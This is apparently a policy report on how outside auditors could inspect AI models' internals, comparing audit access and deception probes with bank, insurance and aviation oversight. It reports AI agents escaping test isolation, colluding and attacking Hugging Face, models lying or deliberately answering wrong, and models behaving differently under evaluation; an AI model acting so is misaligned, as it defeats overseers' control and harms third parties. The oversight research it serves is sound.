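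y = Wx

In a model with two numbers per activation, an auditor sees (1, 0) become (3, 5) and (0, 1) become (2, 4). These outputs are the two columns of W, so the auditor has all of W. At a width of 4,096, recording the inputs and outputs for 4,096 sufficiently different activations would also reveal all of W. Much of a transformer is harder to reconstruct, but anyone who can record the inputs and outputs of a linear step can copy that step. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that some products of weights and activations may be riskier to share than a small subset of the weights themselves.

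Audits that cover real conversations raise privacy concerns. Sharing only the activations wouldn't make the conversations anonymous, because tools such as *Universal Activation Verbalizer* are trained to reconstruct text from activations. Auditors may also receive a version of the model without safeguards, which they could misuse or fail to protect. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the auditors' access, often shortly before a release.

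Some of the resistance predates current models. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

They also reply that a company's employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. This comparison is fair for ideas people carry in their heads but less reassuring for weights, which someone can copy in full. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is a better answer to that risk. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the remaining risk with methods from other industries, including temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and a staff member who coordinates the audit.

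### How much access three audits needed

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what access adds to an audit and whether other resources can replace it. They simulated three audits, training small neural networks to do the auditor's job. They varied together how much of the audited model the network could see (access), how many queries or transcripts it had (data), and how many parameters the network itself had (compute). If an auditor with little access and plenty of data does as well as one with plenty of access and little data, the two resources can replace each other to that extent.

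"Compute" has a narrow meaning here. The networks had target sizes of 500 to 200,000 parameters, so the study provides no evidence on whether an auditor can do without the computation needed for a full set of autoencoders.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The first audit measured how differently a classifier treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

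If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and had an auditing network estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to every layer reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

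Access matters little here because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has. The finding on compute is less general. With 100 queries, the network received 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest networks had only one neuron per layer to process them. An auditor could also estimate the gap with almost no computation by subtracting one average from the other.

**Detecting manipulated evidence.** In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. Suppose the auditor asks about a loan applicant with an income of $30,000, whom the model would reject, and the developer reports the response for someone with $35,000, whom it would approve. "Approve" looks like a normal answer, but the early layers compute their activations from the income, so those activations may fit $35,000 better than $30,000.

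Goyal and colleagues tested how different levels of access help an auditor, using 1,500 small classifiers. An auditor who saw only the final answers did about as well as guessing (an AUROC of about 50%), however much data or compute it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the model's raw score added 8 points, the last hidden layer added 6, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 5. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, and larger networks rarely helped.

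The developer also cheated fairly carefully, choosing a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. In an earlier version that didn't match confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly every substitution.

A real audit would be harder in two ways. The auditing network was trained on labelled examples of honest and manipulated responses from about 1,050 other classifiers, and no regulator has a thousand frontier models to train one on. The dishonest developer also reported real activations, though from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think that inventing several layers of matching activations would be harder than changing an answer, but they didn't test a developer who tried.

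**Detecting lies.** The third audit used four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the auditing network had to pick out the lies. The table shows average AUROC for the largest networks.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 69.8% | 86.3% |
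| Also log-probabilities | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| Also one layer near the output | 92.4% | 98.1% |
| Also five earlier layers | 94.1% | 99.3% |

Using a single layer improved results more than using 30 times as many transcripts. The result was 92.4% with 100 transcripts and that layer, compared with 90.4% with 3,000 transcripts without it. The other five layers added little, and a network 25 times larger added at most 3.5 points.

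How well extra data made up for less access depended on the model. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities (88.3%) beat 100 transcripts with one layer (84.9%). For Qwen, the first option scored 88.4% and the second 98.3%, so extra data was a poor substitute for access to a layer. A standard that required the same access and data from every developer could therefore ask too much of some and too little of others.

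These scores also probably overstate the benefit of internal access. The activations came from runs that included the instruction to deceive, but the text given to the auditor left it out, so the network may have partly detected the instruction, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested the networks on other kinds of lies, average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 99% to 67%.

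For one of these kinds of lie, in which a model deliberately chose a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question, the results for Llama and Mistral were close to 50%, and log-probabilities worked better than activations. When the network was given activations, extra training data also made its results on new lies slightly worse on average. This agrees with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that a probe for one kind of lie often misses another. Deeper access gives auditors better information, but they can still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

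Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access don't appear to replace one another, while Goyal and colleagues conclude that they can. The experiments support each view in part. No amount of data helped an auditor who had only final answers to detect manipulation, but in lie detection, data made up for some missing access. A regulator could therefore decide how much access to require based on what the audit is checking. A bias audit may need only enough ordinary queries, which spares the developer most of the risk. An audit that checks whether a developer's evidence is real needs internal access.

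### Giving access without handing over the weights

An auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, using the developer's computers. This allows almost any analysis, and the weights never leave the building. But it takes time and travel, and the auditor depends on the developer's staff. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without support from the law, companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as effectively as their own employees.

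The alternative is a remote interface that runs white-box analyses on request. An auditor might send 1,000 texts and a probe for layer 40, and receive 1,000 scores. Returning scores instead of activations protects the model much better, since each text produces one number instead of thousands. The protection is incomplete, because someone allowed to run 4,096 different probes on a text can work out its whole activation at that layer. The interface would therefore need to limit such requests, and auditors would need a way to appeal the limits. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to particular requests and someone settles the dispute.

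Auditors can also write their software on a mock model and have the developer run it on the real one. A probe built on the mock model would usually be useless on the real model because the two have different internal coordinates. The auditor would have to submit the whole procedure for building and testing a probe, which the developer would run on the real model to produce a new one. This suits a standard based on procedures rather than fixed tools.

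None of these methods hides the auditor's tests from the developer, who could train the next model to pass them. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, could protect both sides. The developer could load the weights, the auditor could load the tests, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

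### Checking which model and which tool the developer ran

If the developer runs the tool, the auditor has to trust the results unless there is some way to check them. The auditor needs to know that the developer tested the deployed model, used the agreed tool and reported its real output. Goyal and colleagues' manipulation test covers part of the last point. There seems to be no public example of an auditor checking all three for a frontier model, but existing techniques could help with part of the work.

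The developer can identify the model with a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The developer should hand over the fingerprint before seeing the auditor's tool, so that it can't adjust the model to pass. The auditor then checks that the tested files and the files on the servers that answer customers both have that fingerprint. Duan found that quantization hardly affects probes, but a quantized version still has a different fingerprint, so the developer would have to register every version it deploys.

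A matching file doesn't prove that every customer gets that model. The auditor can send the same prompts to the public service and to the audited copy and compare the log-probabilities, allowing for small differences between computers. If the developer sends a random 1% of requests to another model, an auditor who sends 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, even if they would recognize any answer from that model. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 299 prompts. The auditor should send the prompts through ordinary customer accounts so that the developer can't single them out.

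To check the tool and its results, the auditor can repeat a random sample of the work on site. Suppose the developer reports 1,000 probe scores and the auditor recomputes 50 of them. If 10% of the scores are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 0.5%. If only 1% are false, the chance is about 60%. A small sample is therefore likely to catch widespread cheating but may miss a few altered results.

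The auditor should also include test cases with known answers, such as copies of the model with planted flaws, without telling the developer which ones they are. This would catch honest mistakes too, such as a probe applied in the wrong coordinates.

Cryptography might eventually replace some of these checks. An enclave can produce a signed record of the software it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a result came from a particular model and program without revealing the weights. Both establish only that the agreed computation took place, not that the probe detects lying or that the developer serves the same model to everyone.

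### What access evaluators received in 2026

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, is a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's summary of the terms doesn't mention activations, so the study was closer to a thorough audit of behaviour and records than to a mechanistic audit.

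The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR noted the removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew.

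METR acknowledges that because it depended on the companies' goodwill, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A regulator who wanted to compare developers would need an auditor working under different terms.

Some evaluators have worked inside a company. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. This arrangement could suit mechanistic audits because the auditor can use the company's own tools and ask its staff about them.

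An auditor's access can be narrow even after something goes wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a test, communicated with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

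The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100.

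OpenAI was also generous in some respects. It shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and let METR use its models for free to analyse them, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR took no payment. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to provide a more complete set. Without those extra visits, the investigators would have based their conclusions on a less complete set that OpenAI had chosen.

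In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied with a public letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signatories asked for evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. They also asked for access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities at each company.

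The demand for freedom to publish goes further than either of METR's arrangements, since both let companies remove non-public information. In a mechanistic audit, such removals could prevent anyone else from checking the work. A second auditor needs to know which layers, texts, settings and cut-off scores the first one used, and a developer might consider some of those trade secrets. One solution is to give the full technical record to the regulator and any later auditor in confidence, and to publish the finding with an explanation of what the developer removed.

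## How supervisors check risk models that each bank or insurer builds itself

Bank supervisors have long had to compare firms whose models differ inside. A large bank builds its own statistical models to predict how many borrowers will default and how much its traders could lose. Its supervisor uses the results to decide how much capital the bank needs, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Most of the rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities turn into law. The Committee lets banks choose much of the method but fixes what the models must estimate and what happens when the estimates are wrong.

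### One formula for every bank's estimates

For loans, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. It estimates the probability that a borrower defaults within a year (PD). Under the advanced version of the approach, it also estimates the share of the money it would lose in a default (LGD) and the amount the borrower would owe at that point (EAD). A fixed formula turns these estimates into K, the required capital as a share of the loan. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives it in a form equivalent to this:

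K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1−R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M−2.5)b) / (1−1.5b)

The formula assumes that a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. That value depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. N is the normal distribution, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G does the reverse. G(PD) is therefore the threshold that matches the bank's estimate, and G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that it occurs one year in a thousand. R measures how closely the borrower follows the economy. The expression inside N gives the borrower's chance of default in such a year. The formula then subtracts the average loss, PD × LGD, which banks should cover from income and provisions, and adjusts for the loan's maturity in years, M.

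The Committee also fixes R and b. For a company with annual sales of at least €50 million,

R = 0.12w + 0.24(1−w), with w = (1−e^(−50 PD)) / (1−e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln PD)²

Suppose a bank lends such a company €1 million for 2.5 years and estimates a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%. Then R is 0.193 and b is 0.137. The chance of default in the terrible year is

N( (−2.326 + √0.193 × 3.090) / √0.807 ) = N(−1.08) ≈ 14.0%

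and the required capital is

K = (0.45 × 0.140 − 0.01 × 0.45) × 1.26 ≈ 7.4%

or about €73,900. The official table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists a risk weight of 92.32% for this loan. The loan therefore counts as €923,200 of risk-weighted assets, and 8% of that is the same €73,900.

If the bank's model had produced a PD of 0.5%, the risk weight would be 69.61% and the capital about €55,700, a quarter less. Nothing in the formula checks which estimate is right. The Basel Committee acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital, because doing so frees money for profitable investments. It set the bad year at one in a thousand partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates.

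The Committee chose this formula because it makes the capital for a loan depend only on that loan, not on what else the bank owns. The same loan with the same estimates therefore needs the same capital at every bank. More advanced models would take the whole portfolio into account. The Committee encourages banks to use whatever model suits their internal purposes, but doesn't let them replace the common formula.

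### Counting the days a forecast fails

A bank's trading-risk model forecasts value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors backtest the model by comparing its forecasts with actual results. If the VaR is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million that day, the day counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

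Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual profits and losses and once using the result it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. The higher count decides the zone. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving data out.

The table gives the zones and the multiplier that each adds to the capital calculation. The last two columns, from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, show how often chance alone would put a model in each zone. The accurate model has exceptions on 1% of days and the poor one on 3%.

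| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber (yellow in older texts) | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier to 2.00 or may forbid the bank to use the model. Each trading desk also has its own test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the standardised approach, a simpler calculation that the Committee specifies in full.

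The Committee rejected a single pass mark because no number of exceptions reliably separates good models from bad ones. A limit of five would reject about one accurate model in nine, yet a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate would pass 44% of the time. In an amber zone between pass and fail, the supervisor can raise the capital requirement a little and ask the bank for more information. An auditor whose probe gives an uncertain result on an AI model could use a similar middle category, with closer monitoring in place of extra capital.

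Backtesting needs no knowledge of how the model works. A second test, the profit-and-loss attribution test, comes closer to the model's internals by checking whether the model values the bank's positions properly. Banks usually price their trades with detailed systems and use a simpler version inside the risk model. The test runs both on the same unchanged positions for 250 days and compares the daily results.

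The test uses two measures because each misses some differences between the two systems. Spearman correlation checks whether both systems rank the days in the same order, from worst loss to best profit. A risk model that halved every profit and loss would still score a perfect 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the pricing system shows a loss above €1 million on 20% of days and the risk model on only 10%, the gap at that point is 0.10. A desk is green if its correlation is above 0.80 and its KS value is below 0.09. It is red, and loses the right to use its model, if its correlation is below 0.70 or its KS value is above 0.12.

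Interpretability researchers could use the same idea. Zhang and Xin's translated activations had almost exactly the right direction but were about 80 times too small, and one similarity measure didn't reveal the error in size.

### Checks that look inside the model

U.S. supervisors expect banks to have experts examine the model itself. From 2011, the main guidance on this was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

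Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions, data and development testing. Outcomes analysis, such as backtesting, compares the model's results with real events. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works after customers, products or markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. These experts can work for the bank, so supervisors rely heavily on reviewers whom the bank pays, though supervisors can inspect the reviewers' work.

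The guidance accepts that validators may not be able to judge some models by their theory, and suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models as more practical evidence. It also covers models that a bank buys from a vendor who won't reveal the code, data or method, which puts the bank in roughly the same position as an AI auditor with limited access. The bank should still learn how such a model works and monitor its results.

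The SR 26-2 guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about such models before deciding on further measures. The guidance is also not enforceable by itself, so supervisors can act only if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

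European insurers face binding tests. Under the EU's Solvency II directive of 2009, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with an internal model. Articles 120 to 125 of the directive set six tests for that model:

- **Use.** The insurer must rely on the model in its own risk management and decisions. A model that it runs only for the supervisor fails.
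- **Statistical quality.** The insurer must justify its methods, assumptions and data, and update the data at least once a year. The directive doesn't prescribe a method for producing the forecast.
- **Calibration.** The capital must give the same protection as the one-in-200-year standard, even if the model uses another measure or period. Supervisors can make the insurer run the model on benchmark portfolios with outside assumptions.
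- **Profit and loss attribution.** At least once a year, the insurer must check whether the risks in the model explain where its profits and losses came from. Despite the name, this differs from the banks' test.
- **Validation.** The insurer must regularly compare results with experience and test how far they move when key assumptions change.
- **Documentation.** The insurer must describe the model's theory and assumptions, and the circumstances in which it doesn't work well.

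The use test would be a valuable addition to a mechanistic audit. An auditor who is shown a deception probe could ask whether the developer has ever delayed a release because of its results. A developer has much more reason to fix a tool it depends on than one that exists to satisfy a regulator. The documentation test is useful too, since the maths probe that failed on GPT-OSS gave no warning that it was being used outside the conditions in which it works.

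### Giving every bank the same portfolio

A bank can pass all of these checks and still need much less capital than its competitors for the same risks. Supervisors gave banks identical hypothetical portfolios to find out how much they differ. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 17 banks from nine countries ran their own models on 35 trading portfolios. Ten of the banks also ran seven portfolios of complicated credit products. Supervisors then visited six banks to find out why their results differed.

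For the portfolio that combined all 35, required capital ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so one bank would have needed about three times as much as another for the same positions. The standard deviation was 26% of the average. The spread was wider for some individual positions. It was narrower for diversified portfolios because some differences cancelled out. Results generally varied more for more complex products.

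Supervisors' own choices explained little of this variation. Some banks had to multiply their results by a larger number than others, but the range stayed the same when the Committee gave every bank the same multiplier. Most of the variation came from choices that the rules left open, such as how many years of market data to use. When the Committee recalculated VaR with the same data period, scaling and percentile method for every bank, variation fell by about a third. In Mahale's analyses of GPT-2, fixing one setting also left most of the disagreement in place.

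The exercise couldn't show which bank was right, and the Committee didn't try to judge. It also didn't want every bank to give the same answer. If all banks used the same model, they might all misjudge the same risk and make the financial system less stable. The same objection applies to requiring every AI auditor to use the same tool, since a flaw that the tool misses would go unnoticed at every developer.

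A parallel exercise on loans had a more encouraging result. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 banks assessed the same borrowers and largely agreed on which were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. For some outliers, the disagreement was enough to move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

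An AI standard based only on AUROC would miss this kind of disagreement, because two auditors could both score 95% while one flags ten times as many answers as the other. A common-portfolio exercise for auditors would have to compare their cut-offs and final verdicts as well as their rankings.

Three years later, the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared banks' estimates with outcomes for loans to households and small businesses. Averaged over all banks, estimated default probabilities were reasonably close to actual default rates. Estimates of how much a bank loses after a default were less accurate, and individual banks were often much further off than the average. The Committee also found that some estimates had no empirical support and others relied on data about an unrelated type of loan.

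The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, still publishes results from these exercises every year. In the latest market-risk exercise, which covered 43 banks, the EBA (2026) found that variation in VaR estimates was still low by historical standards. Estimates varied more for stressed VaR, which uses data from a crisis, and for losses from defaults and downgrades. For loans, banks' estimates of default probability moved closer together for several types of borrower between 2015 and 2024, while the spread in loss estimates hardly changed.

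Repeated comparison has probably helped, but banks were also following tighter rules and using better data at the same time. The EBA considered most of the remaining deviations in market risk justified, so supervisors question a bank whose result is far from the average rather than penalizing it automatically. This matters for AI audits too, because an auditor who is alone in finding a flaw may be the only one who looked properly.

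### Limiting what a firm can gain

Supervisors also reduced the reward for an optimistic model. The Committee finished its main reforms in *Finalising Basel III* (2017), and Deutsche Bundesbank's *Evolution of Basel III* (2018) lists less variation between banks and less model risk among their goals. The best-known measure is the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (RWA) with its own models and again with the standardised approach, and then uses

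RWA = max(RWA from own models, 0.725 × RWA from the standardised approach)

The 72.5% floor applies once countries have fully phased in the rule. It covers the bank's total rather than each loan, but a bank with only one kind of loan can illustrate its effect. The standardised risk weight for a company without a credit rating is normally 100%, so the floor is 72.5%. For the €1 million loan above, a PD of 1% gives a risk weight of 92.32%, which is already above the floor. With a PD of 0.1%, the weight falls to 29.65% and the capital to about €23,700, but the floor raises the capital to €58,000.

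Once a bank reaches the floor, lowering its estimate further gains it nothing. But the floor doesn't identify the bad models, and it penalises a bank whose loans really are safe enough to justify a lower estimate. If most banks ended up at the floor, supervisors would learn little from the banks' models.

A floor is also useless if it depends on the estimates it is meant to limit. In the 2013 exercise, a "standardised" charge served as the floor for complicated credit products. It varied more than any of the modelled results because banks calculated it using their own estimates of default and loss.

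The Committee went further for low-default portfolios by restricting the most advanced internal models, as Davis Polk's *Basel Committee Finalizes Basel III Reforms* (2017) explains. These portfolios contain loans to borrowers such as large companies and banks, which default so rarely that there is little evidence for testing a model's estimates.

### How far the approach carries over to AI

The banking rules show that supervisors can compare firms without standardizing their models, as long as every firm reports the same well-defined quantities. "Probability of default within one year" means much the same at every bank, and each bank can estimate it however it likes. Mechanistic audits have no such quantities yet, though detection and false-alarm rates on planted flaws could be used.

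Planted-behaviour models would replace the test portfolios, but they are harder to share. A supervisor can send the same list of trades to 17 banks, but someone has to train a flaw into each developer's model separately. Even with identical training data, the flaw may be easier to find in one model than in another. Two audit scores could therefore differ because of the planted flaws rather than the auditors.

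An AI regulator could also copy the output floor. It might require a certain level of monitoring and security for every highly capable model. A good mechanistic audit could reduce those requirements, but not below a fixed minimum, so a developer would gain less by choosing a lenient auditor or a favourable tool. The minimum would have to be based on something the developer can't adjust, such as the model's scores on outside capability tests, rather than on the developer's own estimate of the risk.

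The greatest difference from AI audits is how many failures supervisors can count. A bank that estimates a 1% annual probability of default for its 2,000 borrowers expects 20 defaults a year. If it sees 40 year after year, its estimate is clearly too low. A bank that estimates 0.05% for 100 borrowers expects one default in 20 years, so decades could pass before anyone noticed that the true figure was twice as high. The worst AI failures, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research, are more like the second case. Developers also replace their models within months, so each model has only a short record.

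Banking supervisors responded to this shortage of evidence by limiting how much banks can rely on their own models. An AI regulator who follows their example would accept mechanistic evidence more readily for frequent problems, such as false statements to users, than for rare catastrophic ones. Counting small failures may help assess the risk of catastrophic ones, but nobody knows how well the rate of small failures predicts them.

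A supervisor's benchmark exercise also doesn't change how reliably borrowers repay their loans, whereas an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated. Backtesting an AI model would therefore require records from ordinary use as well as from audits, and even those would miss failures that nobody noticed.

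## How unique aircraft, medical devices and security products are certified

Aviation regulators also have to judge designs with little failure history. Their rules for airliners allow a catastrophic system failure only about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly a new design for that long before selling it. Regulators therefore specify what the manufacturer must show and let it propose evidence that suits the design. Security products and medical devices are certified in a similar way.

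### Rules written for one design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a special condition, a regulation for one particular design, when the general airworthiness rules don't cover a novel feature. Under the FAA's *Special conditions* rule, the special condition must make the design as safe as the general rules would.

In March 2026, the FAA applied this to ZeroAvia's ZA601, an electric aircraft engine, in its *Special Conditions* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Crafts Special Rules for Electric Airplane Engines*, the company must, among other things, run the engine at excessive speed and torque, measure its vibration, and analyse containment. If ZeroAvia later adds another model with the same novel feature to the engine's certificate, the same conditions apply.

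The FAA and the manufacturer also have to agree on a means of compliance, the tests or analyses that will count as evidence. They often settle disputed or novel points in a document called an issue paper. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the process, because approving new kinds of aircraft has historically taken years.

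Special conditions can eventually become general rules. In June, the FAA proposed adding those it issues often to its rules for large aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). An AI regulator could start the same way, by agreeing on evidence with one developer at a time and standardizing whatever recurs. But approvals would have to be much faster to keep up with new models.

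### One software objective, from requirement to evidence

Most manufacturers follow DO-178C for software, a standard that an international committee completed in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply. DO-178C lists objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence to keep. Software must meet more objectives if its failure could do more harm.

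| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |

The last column shows one of those objectives, structural coverage. Suppose a requirement is that the thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deploys only if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer mistakenly writes "or" instead of "and".

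A tester first tries the software with both conditions true, and the reverser deploys. With both false, it doesn't. Both results are correct, and the decision has been both true and false, so these tests meet the Level B coverage requirement without revealing the mistake. For Level A, the tester must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. That requires a test with the lever pulled in flight, which reveals the mistake because the reverser deploys when it shouldn't.

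The manufacturer keeps the requirement, the test results, a coverage report, and links from the requirement to the code and tests. At Level A, someone independent of the programmer checks the coverage. If the tests never run some of the code, the manufacturer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. This process would probably reveal a hidden function with a secret trigger.

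A coverage check like this would help an AI auditor, but it doesn't work on neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that every neuron helps process every input to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The tester still wouldn't know what the network would do with a different input.

### Qualifying a tool for a stated use

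A faulty coverage tool could hide a fault in the aircraft's software. A companion standard, DO-330, therefore sets requirements for the tools themselves. According to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, a manufacturer must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on the errors it could cause or miss. For Level A software, a tool that writes code needs the strictest of five levels, because its errors could end up in the aircraft. A tool that checks code can only miss an error, so it normally needs the least strict level, or the next level up if the manufacturer uses its results to skip some other check. The qualification covers a stated use, and the FAA expects a new analysis when the tool or its operating environment changes.

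This would suit interpretability tools well. If an auditor uses a deception probe only to choose which transcripts to read first, a missed lie does little harm. But if nobody reads transcripts that score low, the auditor needs much stronger evidence that the probe works. Moving the probe to another developer's model would count as a change of environment, so the auditor would have to retest it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, similarly recommends qualifying an AI tool used in aviation if people rely on its output for safety without independently verifying it.

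### What aviation has issued for machine learning

The FAA began with a modest neural network, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, and Collins and the FAA treated the network as Level D. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder, although one of them, Cofer, works for Collins.

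The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance on machine learning. It asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA also wants engineers and auditors to be able to explain how a model produces its results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects additional safety measures when they can't fully understand the model's internal logic. An AI regulator could similarly require closer monitoring of a model whose internals the auditor can't explain.

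EASA published its first proposed AI specifications in November 2025. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the public comments or published a second proposal for individual areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June 2026, it also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

The two regulators are also helping to develop a joint industry standard for machine learning, ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. EASA has also said it will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at Levels A or B.

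The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence about the finished model's errors, how far its output changes when an input changes slightly, and what it does outside its intended conditions. For AI audits, this position favours standardizing the performance an auditor must demonstrate rather than the procedure. But the FAA can ask for this evidence because the altitude adviser has one job and a known range of inputs, and a chatbot has neither.

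### A common form for security products

Makers of products such as firewalls and smart cards can have them certified under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. A protection profile lists the requirements for a class of products. Each maker then explains how its own product meets those requirements in a document called a security target.

The standard supplies many requirements as sentences with blanks. One requires, roughly, that the product detect [a number of] failed login attempts and then [take some action]. A profile might limit the number to between one and ten. One maker could choose five attempts and a 15-minute lock, and another could choose three attempts and a permanent lock. A laboratory tests each product against that product's own target, but a buyer can see that both meet the same requirement.

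A mechanistic audit could use the same form: "The auditor's tools must detect at least [90%] of models with [a hidden goal], planted by [these methods], and wrongly flag no more than [5%] of sound ones." The regulator would fill in the blanks. Each auditor would state which tools it used, on which layers and with what cut-offs.

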